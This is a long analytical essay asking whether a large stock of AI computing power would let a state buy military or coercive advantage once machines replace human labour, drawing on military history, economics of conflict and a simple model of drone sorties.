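# Does a large stock of computing power give military or coercive advantage when machines replace human labour?

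## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Governments turn money into armed force by paying people such as soldiers, pilots, mechanics, intelligence analysts and weapons engineers. Without these people, the money buys little force. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of their work, and they run on specialised computer chips that a rich enough buyer can buy or rent. The claim is that a country or company with a very large stock of these chips could therefore turn its wealth into force more directly than rich states have managed before. Its terms come from economics, strategy and computer engineering.

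### Chips, models and machine workers

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations side by side. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on two numbers, and often compare other chips with Nvidia's H100. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, an H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 operations a second. Over a year, that is roughly 10^18 operations for each dollar of the purchase price, not counting the cost of cabling, cooling or electricity.

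A compute stock is the set of AI chips that a state or company owns or can command, with the power and buildings to run them. The stock yields a flow of computation, as a fleet of lorries yields tonnes moved per day. The flow does not keep: a chip that stands idle on Monday cannot do Monday's work on Tuesday. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, measure a nation's power in AI mainly by this flow, in zettaFLOPS, or units of 10^21 operations per second. (They keep the word "stock" for a total of operations, which is a different use.)

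Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted a world stock equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of it. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

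A company can use chips it doesn't own. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). This is why the definition includes the words "or can command". The big owners are companies, and a government can count their chips towards its own strength only as far as law, contract or pressure lets it direct their use.

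Training and inference compete for the same chips. Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, which can number in the trillions, until the model captures the patterns in its data. Inference runs the finished model on new material. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one, because a developer can copy the trained parameters at will, but every running copy needs its own chips. Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models without paying for their training, so a state that does so needs its stock of chips only for inference.

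More training widens the range of tasks that a model can do, and more inference lets more copies work on them. An operator can also substitute inference for training by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best answer. In the equations of *GATE*, multiplying the inference used on a task by ι has the same effect as multiplying the training by ι^(1/m), where m lies between about 1 and 2. With m at 2, a model trained with 10^30 operations and given 100 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^31. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten. It also reduces the number of copies that can run, since the same chips support a hundredth as many at 100 times the computation per task.

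Language models read and write text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of one. Suppliers also meter and price inference by the token, as *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes, so tokens serve roughly the same purpose for these systems as hours do for hired labour. A machine worker is one running copy of an AI system doing work that a person would otherwise do. The number of machine workers that a stock of computing power can support depends on how many tokens the chips produce and how many the job takes. A hard job can take thousands of times as many tokens as an easy one.

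### Substitutes, complements and the input that runs short

Economists call one thing a substitute for another if it replaces the other, and a complement if it makes the other more valuable. The same system can be a substitute for one thing and a complement to another. Translation software is a substitute for a human translator. It is also a complement to the antennas that pick up foreign radio traffic, because it makes it worthwhile to collect recordings that nobody would have time to listen to.

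The binding constraint is the input in shortest supply, so adding more of any other input has no effect. Suppose a drone unit has 100 drones, 60 pilots and 40 warheads, and each attack uses up one drone and one warhead and occupies one pilot. The unit can make 40 attacks, and adding a thousand machine pilots would not change that. If it had started with 90 warheads, the machine pilots would have raised the number of attacks from 60 to 90, at which point the warheads would have run out.

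The definition of a compute stock includes power and buildings as well as chips, because chips can't compute without them. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a country strong in chips can grow for a while and then stall because it lacks the electricity or cooling water to run them in data centres.

### Taking and hurting

Military power is the ability to destroy, seize or hold against armed opposition. Coercion is getting an opponent to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening harm or loss. The economist Thomas Schelling described this as the difference between brute force and the power to hurt in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). His example of brute force is hunting down and exterminating Comanches, and his example of coercion is raiding Comanche villages to make the Comanches behave. The suffering might have looked much the same in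 both cases, but only the raids depended on a decision by the victims.

Schelling's distinction matters for chips because, as he observed, opposing strengths can cancel out, but an enemy's grief does not reduce one's own. If two rivals both triple their machine workforces, neither necessarily gains ground, but each may be able to do the other more damage. A lead in chips should therefore give a bigger advantage in a contest to seize and hold territory than in an exchange of threats, where the weaker side may still be able to do unbearable harm.

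Coercion also has requirements that no amount of labour can meet. The victim must understand what the other side wants and believe that harm will come if he refuses but not if he complies. Schelling thought violence was most successful when it was threatened and never used, and such a threat depends on what the victim believes.

In the same chapter, in an aside about drivers who hog the road, Schelling wrote that the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. He also considered whether the German offensive at Verdun in 1916 was meant to make the loss of young men so painful to France that surrender would come as a relief. A state whose front line consists of machines gives its enemy much less of that kind of leverage. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore make a state harder to coerce even if it made the state no stronger, although the enemy could still threaten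 its cities.

### The claim in two steps

The claim starts from the premise that a state can buy force only to the extent that it can hire the people it needs. "Hiring" here includes finding these people, training them (which may take years), and trusting them with secrets and weapons.

The general form of this argument appears in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an online essay whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. The essay's main example is the rocket company Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much better funding for most of its history and employs almost as many people (11,000 against 13,000), but SpaceX has beaten it decisively. According to the essay, money was not enough because people without talent in a field are bad at recognising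 it in others, talent is scarce, and the best people often want something other than pay. AI would remove these obstacles because a buyer can run as many copies of one excellent machine worker as the available chips allow.

A few stories about brilliant engineers are weak evidence about armies. Most military jobs need large numbers of ordinarily competent people, and states can conscript as well as hire. The essay's reasoning applies best to the few specialities where one gifted person outperforms many average ones, such as weapons design or hacking, and much less to jobs like driving lorries.

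Machines add force beyond what a state's money could already buy only where the state cannot hire enough people to do the work. Suppose a defence ministry could hire 500 more supply clerks tomorrow but has better uses for the money. Machine clerks would save it some wages, which it could spend on missiles, but a slightly larger budget would have bought the same missiles. Now suppose the ministry needs 500 analysts who speak a particular dialect and hold security clearances, and only 80 such people exist. It could not fill the remaining posts this year, whatever its budget. Machine analysts might do that work, if they were good enough, and would then give the ministry a capability it could not previously buy.

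The line between the two cases is blurry. Higher pay does attract more recruits, though slowly and at a rising cost, so "could not hire" is a matter of degree. If machine labour became extremely cheap, the savings on easily hired staff could also be large enough to matter, but they would be worth only what the ministry could buy with them. In the case of the analysts, the gain lasts until some other input becomes the limit, as the warheads did for the drone unit.

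### Where people disagree

The best-known statement of the case for chips is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state's influence used to rest on wealth and population, but that automation changes this because a collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". They write that possession of advanced chips "may define a nation's power".

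That passage makes a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. It is about economic power, and it concludes that nations with more chips could outcompete others economically. It also says that power depends on how capable the AI systems are, as well as on the number of chips available to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't estimate there how many chips match how many workers, and they give no military example. They argue separately that AI could bring military dominance because it might help to invent new weapons. They also want states to build drones at home as well as chips, which would make little sense if chips were enough.

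Others expect a similar shift from labour to computing, but more tentatively. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likens compute to oil and steel and suggests it may become directly convertible into many forms of mental work over the coming decade or decades. The comparison with oil supports something weaker than the claim, because oil fuelled tanks without replacing them or their crews. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that advantage in scientific competition will depend less on scarce, highly trained people than on abundant computing. If an attempt costs little enough, it makes sense to set an AI system on a problem even when its chance of success is a tiny fraction of a good human team's.

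Against this, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI makes human judgement more valuable in war, because machines make predictions easier to obtain and judgement complements prediction. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think that small models built for one task can have serious military effects without a large stock of computing power. Such models may need only onboard computing, meaning computation on a chip carried by the weapon or vehicle. A state short of shells and missiles also stays short of them however many chips it owns, unless its machine workers can get more of them made. A large stock is also a target, as Clancy and Naugle illustrate with Iran's attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026.

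These objections apply to different steps in the claim, which is that chips provide machine workers, the workers perform military tasks, the tasks add force, and force brings a political result. Chips provide workers only while they have power and have not been destroyed. The workers must then do military tasks well enough for a commander to rely on them. Completed tasks add force only where there are ammunition, vehicles and sensors to make use of them. Force brings a political result only if it takes the thing in dispute or persuades an opponent to give it up.

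## How well money has bought military power when people did the fighting

In a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* titled *That contrary to the vulgar opinion, money is not the sinews of war*, the Florentine official and writer Niccolò Machiavelli denied that money buys military power. The saying he attacked came from the Roman historian Quintus Curtius, who told of a Spartan king so short of cash that he feared his soldiers would desert. The king fought at once and lost, though he might have won without fighting if he had had enough money to wait a few days.

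Machiavelli replied that money alone can't get a ruler good soldiers, but good soldiers can easily get him money. Darius of Persia had great treasure and still lost to Alexander. When a king of Macedonia showed his gold to envoys from a tribe of Gauls, hoping to frighten them, the Gauls broke off peace talks to take it. Machiavelli did call money "most necessary in a secondary place", and he admitted that an empty treasury can force a commander into a bad battle, as hunger or the approach of enemy reinforcements can.

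Machiavelli thought that war took both money and good soldiers, and that a lack of good soldiers was usually what limited a state's power. His evidence is a list of rich powers that lost, which can't show how often the richer side won. Sparta's defeat of Athens, which he presents as a triumph of good soldiers over wealth, is evidence against him, because Sparta won that war at sea with Persian silver. The Greek historian Xenophon records that the Persian prince Cyrus raised the pay of Sparta's oarsmen from three obols a day to four. Whether money buys military power depends on the kind of labour needed, and oarsmen were for hire all over the Aegean, so whoever paid better could get more of them.

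### Why some military labour is not for sale

Money can fail to buy military labour because skill takes years to build, people won't risk their lives for pay, the population is too small, or no contract can secure loyalty.

Skill is the easiest of these to document. The political scientist Michael Beckley points out in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) that basic training may take a few months, but officers need years of training and academies to provide it, and skill fades unless units keep drilling. The Soviet army had trouble drilling because its equipment wore out. Its T-62 tank engines reportedly lasted 500 hours or less, so the army kept its weapons in storage and brought them out for special exercises once or twice a year. Paying the crews more would not have given them more time to train in their tanks.

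Employers pay extra for risky work on oil rigs and fishing boats, and some people will accept a high risk of death if the sum is large enough or their families will receive it. But the pay they demand rises with the risk, and someone who enlisted for the money has a reason to hang back once the shooting starts. States have mostly dealt with this by appealing to patriotism or by conscripting people and punishing those who run away.

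A small population sets a harder limit on the military power a state can buy. Kuwait had a far higher income per person than Iraq in 1990, and Iraq overran it in about two days. A rich state with few citizens can hire foreigners or find a protector, but it cannot recruit more citizens than it has by raising wages.

Loyalty is the hardest thing to buy, because a contract works only when the employer can check the work and a court can punish a breach. A ruler can't observe how hard a distant battalion fought, and no court can enforce a contract against an army that seizes the treasury. Rulers who fear their own officers often weaken the army to protect themselves. The usual methods, according to Beckley, include purging officers, promoting the loyal over the able and restricting communication between units. A government that does this may spend heavily on its armed forces and deliberately get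 less military power for it. Fear of disloyalty also matters when rulers need soldiers to act against their own public.

### Wealth and results in battle

Beckley asked whether rich countries fight better, and whether their money is the reason. He started with the data from *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), in which Biddle and Long concluded that education, good relations between civilian leaders and the military, and Western culture explained why democracies did well in war. The data cover 381 battles fought since 1900. The original version, compiled for the US Army, contained significant errors, so Biddle and Long removed battles that had been counted twice and corrected historical mistakes.

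Beckley measured the outcome of each battle by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. A low ratio means the attacker fought well. He also calculated the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person, which is 0.5 if the two countries are equally rich and 0.67 if the attacker is twice as rich. He then ran a regression to estimate how the loss-exchange ratio changes with this share while holding other factors constant, including troop numbers, tanks, aircraft, artillery, schooling, religion, democracy and recent coups.

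Income per person had a coefficient of -1.89 on the logarithm of the loss-exchange ratio. If that is a natural logarithm, an attacker twice as rich per person as the defender would suffer about 27% fewer casualties per casualty inflicted than an attacker with the same income as the defender. An attacker four times as rich would suffer about 43% fewer. Schooling and Western culture no longer had a statistically significant effect once income was included. Coups still worsened military performance, and democracies did worse than other states of similar wealth.

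Beckley's result on military budgets matters most for the claim about chips. When he included only income per person and military spending per soldier, each was associated with better military results. When he added the other factors, the effect of income remained but the effect of spending fell to roughly zero. He concluded that effectiveness "cannot be bought; it must be developed". He argues that a developed economy already has the engineers, mechanics and managers an army needs, and that a poor country can't produce them by raising its defence budget.

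Fascist Italy is his best illustration. In the mid-1930s it spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but in 1938 it had only 2.8% of the world's manufacturing output. It entered the Second World War with biplanes that flew half as fast as Allied aircraft. Its tanks weighed 3.5 tons and had two machine guns each, while Allied tanks weighed 20 tons.

These results are less solid than the article's abstract suggests. Biddle and Long's original factors accounted for 42% of the variation in loss-exchange ratios, and adding income raised this only to 46%, so more than half of the variation remains unexplained. Beckley also tried measuring development by steel production and by energy use. Both measures were significant on their own but not once he included the variables for culture, two of which became significant again. The same pairs of enemies appear repeatedly in the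 data, and he had too few battles to control for every pair. The finding that rich countries lose fewer soldiers for each enemy casualty seems well supported to me in its simple form, but the claim that income matters and culture doesn't is much less certain.

A favourable loss-exchange ratio does not guarantee victory. An army that kills ten enemies for each soldier it loses will still be beaten by an opponent with eleven times as many soldiers. Across the modern era, the side with fewer resources has won about half of all wars. Beckley argues that hopeless mismatches seldom become wars because the weaker side gives in first, so the wars that do occur are those in which something else, such as determination, has made up for the weaker side's lack of resources. That is plausible, but it means the record of wars is a poor guide to what wealth can achieve through threats.

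Beckley later proposed, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), measuring national power as gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per person, to capture both the size and the quality of an economy. In his earlier article's figures for 1850, Britain's GDP was half of India's, but its income per person was four times as high. Beckley's measure therefore makes Britain twice as powerful as India, which fits Britain's rule over India much better than the opposite ratio given by GDP alone. The measure is unreliable for countries that live on oil, because a Gulf state can have a high income per person without the factories and technical workforce that such an income normally indicates.

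### The argument over how armies fight

Stephen Biddle, the co-author whose data Beckley reused, argues instead in *Military Power* (2004) that the deciding factor in battle since the early twentieth century has been how armies use their forces. Modern firepower slaughters troops who move in the open. Armies survive it by using what Biddle calls the "modern system". They spread out, hide, use terrain for cover and pin the enemy down with fire while small units advance on their own initiative. The system also requires infantry, tanks and artillery to work together, and commanders to arrange their defences in depth and keep troops in reserve.

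One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in Normandy in July 1944. The British attacked with three armoured divisions after an enormous air bombardment, but a much weaker German force, dug in across defences many kilometres deep, stopped them within a few days. Biddle also found that the usual measures of material strength predicted the results of battles about as well as a coin toss.

Beckley objects that Biddle's test was unfair because it compared each side's total resources with casualty ratios, which reflect the quality of the troops. Big, poor countries often make up for bad armies with numbers, so we shouldn't expect total resources to predict the ratios. Resources per person are the right comparison, and they do predict the ratios.

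I think Beckley is right on that point, but it doesn't refute Biddle's theory. The modern system is difficult to carry out, and Beckley himself thinks rich countries fight well partly because their soldiers and officers are more skilled. They mainly disagree about whether skill follows from wealth. Beckley thinks it mostly does, and that poor states that run wars competently, such as North Vietnam, are exceptions. Biddle thinks armies with similar resources can make very different choices about training and tactics, and that a government may reject the modern system because it means trusting junior officers to act on their own.

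The 1991 Gulf War shows how hard it is to tell how much military power money buys. American tanks could destroy Iraqi T-72s at distances of up to 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds, some fired from within 500 metres, often failed to damage the American tanks. Beckley attributes the gap to differences between the economies in which the tanks were designed. Biddle has argued that the technology was so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post sentries far enough forward, and that a better-trained army would have inflicted much heavier losses on the Americans for the same ground. These explanations can both be true, and nobody can rerun the battle with competent Iraqi crews to see how much each mattered.

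Either way, Iraq could not have fixed the problem quickly by spending more. It had money for imported tanks, but buying tanks does not supply skill, experience, morale or leadership, which The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, lists among the things Biddle groups under force employment.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

States that couldn't develop good weapons used to be able to catch up by stealing the designs. Imperial Germany needed only three years to build its own version of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, and the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States did. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China has not Caught up yet*, argue that stealing designs no longer works well because weapons have become so much more complex. They compare China's attempts to match American stealth fighters to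 Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War.

Their explanation turns on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by doing a job and can't fully write down. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Andrea Gilli said that this knowledge is spread across a huge number of people, so kidnapping one brilliant engineer would not help. A stolen blueprint may not cover the tiny errors that can ruin an advanced weapon. Mauro Gilli's examples were rinsing a new weld in water with slightly too much chloroform, letting the diameter of an engine's cooling holes vary slightly, and placing a perfect part against another that may make it corrode.

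Jet engines were their strongest evidence that money doesn't solve the problem. China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, but according to Mauro Gilli its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests. Progress can also be slowest near the end of a project. The two men wrote in The Washington Post that engineers on the American F-117 stealth aircraft had estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the project's total cost.

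Those remarks are seven years old, and China has advanced since then. In 2021 it flew J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines at an air show, though that does not prove the engines are as reliable as their American equivalents. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology, while agreeing that advanced technologies are difficult to copy. It also cites the US Defense Department's 2021 judgement that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies. The think tank CNAS had already warned in 2019 that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology. Money bought China a great deal of military capability, but China also had to spend decades building up a workforce. The Gillis are therefore right that catching up takes a long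 time, but less persuasive about whether it can succeed.

Their argument also applies to only some of the weapons armies use. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts it for the most sophisticated systems but points out that many industrialised countries can get cruise and ballistic missiles. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Three years later, Russia and Ukraine were at war, and both went on to build cheap drones in enormous numbers. A state with money and ordinary factories may do better with thousands of simple weapons than with a few dozen bad copies of an American fighter.

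Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) offers a more general way to tell which weapons money can buy, based on how much an innovation costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and also require a navy to learn to run an airfield at sea, and very few navies have managed it. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but Horowitz found that established militant groups with their own ways of operating often failed to take it up, while newer groups adopted it quickly. A rich state can pay for an innovation at once but will find the organisational change much harder, particularly if senior officers owe their careers to the old methods.

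### Gulf money, foreign soldiers and Russian bonuses

Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen is close to a natural experiment in putting equipment purchases first. When it began bombing the Houthi movement in 2015, Saudi Arabia was one of the world's largest arms importers and had modern American and British aircraft. Yemen was one of the poorest countries in the Middle East. When a truce began in April 2022, the Houthis still held the capital and could fire missiles and drones into Saudi territory.

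Beckley's account of poor countries with modern weapons only partly fits the Saudi war in Yemen. He describes states that buy advanced tanks and aircraft and then can't keep them running because they lack spare parts and technicians. Saudi Arabia could afford both, and foreign contractors helped to keep its aircraft flying. But its leaders weren't willing to send the army into the mountains of northern Yemen to take and hold ground. They may have doubted the army's skill, feared casualties or judged that the prize wasn't worth it. The Houthis also had Iranian help and favourable terrain. The war therefore shows that an expensive arsenal can fail without infantry to follow it up, but not how much of the failure was due to labour.

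The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which fought on the Saudi side and has only about a million citizens, tried to hire soldiers too. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the UAE had hired a company linked to Erik Prince, founder of the security firm Blackwater, to build a battalion of 800 foreign troops under a $529 million contract. In 2015 the paper reported that the UAE had sent about 450 Latin American soldiers to Yemen, many of them Colombians.

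Colombia had spent decades fighting guerrillas, and its veterans earned much more in the Gulf than at home. Hiring them gave the UAE experienced soldiers despite its small population, without the years it takes to train them. This was possible only because another state had already trained these men at its own expense. A few hundred of them also could not occupy a country. If several rich states had each wanted 50,000 experienced infantrymen, they would have bid for the same limited supply of veterans.

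Russia's recruitment for its war in Ukraine is the best modern test of whether people will risk death for money, because the numbers are large and the danger is obvious. In September 2022, seven months into the full-scale invasion, Russia was so short of soldiers that it forcibly called up 300,000 reservists. The order was unpopular, and many men fled abroad. Since then the government has relied mainly on volunteers and has had to keep raising its offer. In the summer of 2024 President Vladimir Putin raised the federal signing bonus from 195,000 roubles to 400,000. Moscow's city government added 1.9 million roubles, close to two years' pay at the average Russian wage.

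Russia's signing bonuses worked, at least for recruiting soldiers. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that about 450,000 people signed contracts in 2024. He had reason to exaggerate, but Russia did keep attacking through heavy losses that year without another mass call-up. If all 450,000 had received Moscow's bonus, the bonuses would have cost about 855 billion roubles, or roughly 6% of Russia's 13.5 trillion rouble defence budget for 2025. Most regions paid less than Moscow, but this estimate excludes wages and payments to the families of the dead.

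Hundreds of thousands of people will risk their lives for pay in a fairly poor country with a big population and a government that can also appeal to patriotism. Russia's bonuses recruited men who could handle a rifle after a short period of training, but they could not buy experienced officers to replace the dead ones. In the autumn of 2022, pay alone had not produced enough soldiers in time. Machine infantrymen would therefore mostly save Russia money, while machines that could do an experienced company commander's job would increase its military power.

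Russia also paid for a capable force that did not stay loyal. The Wagner Group, a private army financed by the state, recruited tens of thousands of convicts by promising them pardons and did much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. In June 2023 its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, quarrelled with the defence ministry, seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and sent a column towards Moscow. Putin said afterwards that the state had paid more than 86 billion roubles over the previous year to maintain Wagner.

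### Replacing soldiers with equipment

Long before AI, governments that couldn't get enough soldiers, or didn't want to risk their lives, used machines instead. The United States did this on a huge scale in the 1950s. As *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts, it chose not to match the Soviet Union's larger army soldier for soldier, and relied on nuclear weapons, long-range bombers and missiles to deter an attack. This strategy depended on a large American lead in nuclear weapons that could reach their targets, so it worked best while that lead lasted.

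Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) explains why democracies in particular prefer a military with a lot of equipment and few soldiers at risk. Where wealth is unequal, the rich pay most of the taxes, so the typical voter pays a small share of the cost of a bomber. A conscript army would burden the same voter much more, because he or his children might have to serve in it. Caverley concludes that because war burdens these voters so little, they become more willing to use military force, even in conflicts where equipment is a poor substitute for soldiers.

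Caverley's main example of such a conflict is the American war in Vietnam. Fighting guerrillas takes large numbers of soldiers to patrol villages, get to know the people and learn who passes through at night. The United States relied heavily on artillery and air power instead. These could destroy a supply depot, but they could not replace patrols, and they often killed villagers whose help the army needed. Caverley thinks that American leaders partly understood this and chose firepower anyway because voters would tolerate its cost for longer. Other historians put more weight on the army's own habits, formed while preparing for a war against Soviet tanks in Europe. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both would have led to the same tactics.

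Replacing soldiers with equipment also eased the shortage of people willing to die but worsened the shortage of skilled people. An air force puts far fewer people in danger than an infantry army of the same cost, and a small country can staff one more easily. But every aircraft needs pilots and mechanics with years of training, and designing new aircraft takes the kind of experienced workforce that China spent decades building.

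## A model of when machines add force that wages could not buy

A small model shows when machine workers would relieve a shortage of skilled people such as pilots. Suppose a force consists of drones, and each flight, or sortie, takes one airframe and one hour of an operator's time.

### One airframe, one operator-hour

Let K be the number of airframes ready to fly each day and H the operator-hours that people can supply. C is the compute that the state gives to the job, and m is the number of machine workers that one unit of compute can run. If each machine worker counts as one operator-hour a day, the force F, in sorties, is

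F = min(K, H + mC)

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

In an invented example, side A has 10,000 airframes but only 2,000 operator-hours a day, and side B has 4,000 of each. A flies 2,000 sorties and B flies 4,000. If the odds of success are proportional to force, A's chance of winning is 2,000 out of 6,000, or about 0.33. If A then acquires compute worth 10,000 operator-hours, it can fly all 10,000 airframes, and its chance rises to 10,000 out of 14,000, or about 0.71. Doubling the compute adds nothing, because A has no more airframes to fly. The same compute would not help B, which already has enough operator-hours to fly all its airframes.

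If A could have hired the operators, compute would have saved it money and added no force. Let H_max be the most operator-hours that A could hire at any wage it can pay. The force that machines add beyond what wages could buy is then

min(K, H_max + mC) − min(K, H_max)

With H_max at 2,000, machines add 8,000 sorties. With H_max at 5,000 they add 5,000, and with H_max at 10,000 or more they add none.

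Suppose an operator costs $50 an hour, a machine worker costs $5 an hour, and A's drones cost $1,000 each and can be used only once. Using machines for 8,000 hired hours a day would save $360,000, enough for about 360 more drones. That would raise A's force by 3.6%, whereas the same machines would multiply it by five if A could not hire anyone. The savings would buy more drones if drones were cheaper or operators cost more.

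The example overstates the advantage of compute, because a state that could find only 2,000 operator-hours would not normally buy 10,000 airframes. It might end up with that many if its factories produced drones faster than its schools trained operators, or if many operators had died. To reach 10,000 sorties, a state that starts out balanced, like B, would have to buy 6,000 more airframes as well as the compute. Machine labour would still let it grow past the limit on recruits, but it would have to pay full price for the extra airframes.

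The formula also treats a machine worker as a perfect replacement for a person. Suppose a human has to spend 15 minutes on every sortie, perhaps to approve the target. A's 2,000 human hours then allow at most 8,000 sorties, however much compute A has, and its chance of winning cannot rise above 0.67. This is a simple form of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that machines make human judgement more valuable.

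### When hardware can partly replace labour

In the strict version, an airframe without an operator is useless, but real forces can partly make up for a shortage of either. A state short of operators can buy drones that fly themselves to a set of coordinates, and a state short of drones can have its operators spend longer choosing each target. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing buyer would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%.

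A standard formula that allows for any elasticity, here with equal weight on hardware and labour, is

F = [½K^ρ + ½(H + mC)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

As σ approaches 0, this becomes the strict case. At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of the product of K and total labour. F now measures force in equivalents of a normal sortie, so it can exceed the number of airframes. B's force is 4,000 at every elasticity because its inputs are equal. A's force varies with the elasticity as follows, with its chance of winning in brackets.

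| Elasticity σ | No compute | Compute worth 10,000 hours | Compute worth 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 (0.33) | 10,000 (0.71) | 10,000 (0.71) |
| 0.5 | 3,333 (0.45) | 10,909 (0.73) | 13,750 (0.77) |
| 1 | 4,472 (0.53) | 10,954 (0.73) | 14,832 (0.79) |

A higher elasticity makes the first batch of compute matter less, because A was already managing with few operators. The second batch, which was worthless before, now adds a few percentage points. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited machine labour could not raise A's force above 20,000. At an elasticity of 1, force has no upper limit, but each doubling of labour multiplies it by only 1.41.

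The elasticity probably depends on the job and on the time available to adjust. A crew can do little in a week to change an aircraft designed around a pilot. Over ten years, engineers can design one that needs no pilot, or a cheaper one that a state can afford to lose. So the strict case fits a short war fought with existing equipment better than a long arms race.

### From force to the chance of winning

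The rule that turned sorties into a chance of winning is a contest success function, which gives each side's probability of victory for any pair of forces. The commonest kind depends on the ratio of the forces:

p_A = F_A^d / (F_A^d + F_B^d)

The exponent d is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in force affects the result. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it as a crucial determinant of the outcome in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). The example used d = 1. With d = 2, A's compute would raise its chance of winning from 0.20 to 0.86, but with d = 0.5 the increase would be only from 0.41 to 0.61.

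Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, recount a derivation of d = 1. If each side's force is multiplied by a random number that stands for luck, drawn from an exponential distribution, and the side with the larger product wins, then A's probability of winning is exactly F_A/(F_A + F_B). An exponential distribution allows for a lot of luck, and a higher d corresponds to less of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions when they wrote, so the rise from 1/3 to 0.71 illustrates the reasoning and should not be taken as a forecast.

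Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a second kind of function that depends on the difference between the forces:

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F_B − F_A)))

Here k sets how much each extra unit of force matters. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a close to ideal battle, with uniform ground, full information and weapons that stay effective throughout. He thought the difference form suited wars in which the loser can hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

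The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters if both sides acquire machine workers. Suppose compute and new hardware together multiply both forces by five. Under the ratio form, each side's chance of winning stays the same, but under the difference form the stronger side's chance rises because the gap in sorties is five times as wide.

Neither form, as written, gives the defender an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add one by weighting the two forces unequally. If A is attacking and B's force counts three times as much as A's, flying all 10,000 airframes increases A's force fivefold but raises its chance of winning only from 0.14 to 0.45, so A would still probably lose.

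### Why the poorer side may fight harder

So far A's and B's forces have been fixed. In practice, a state decides how much of its wealth to put into arms. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because it is rational for them to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, each side divides its resources between weapons and civilian production, and the winner takes both sides' civilian output. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rich side has resources of 200 and the poor side 100, that they are equally productive, and that d is 1. Both are fighting over the same total output, and moving a unit of resources into weapons reduces that total by the same amount whichever side does it. Both therefore put 75 units into weapons, which is 37.5% of the rich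 side's resources and 75% of the poor side's. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 150 units of output, even though the rich side began with twice the resources.

Parity fails when the gap in wealth is large enough. With resources of 400 against 50, the poor side wants more weapons than it can afford, so it spends all 50 on them. The rich side's best response is to spend 100 on weapons, which gives it a two-in-three chance of winning. The poor side started with a ninth of the total resources but still has a one-in-three chance of taking everything. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side gains in relative terms only when conflict is decisive enough. He later tested the paradox with Durham and Smith in laboratory games, which gave it some support. Copyright Evidence's *Durham, Hirshleifer, Smith (1998)* describes how they compared players who kept the same partner with players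 who changed partners every round.

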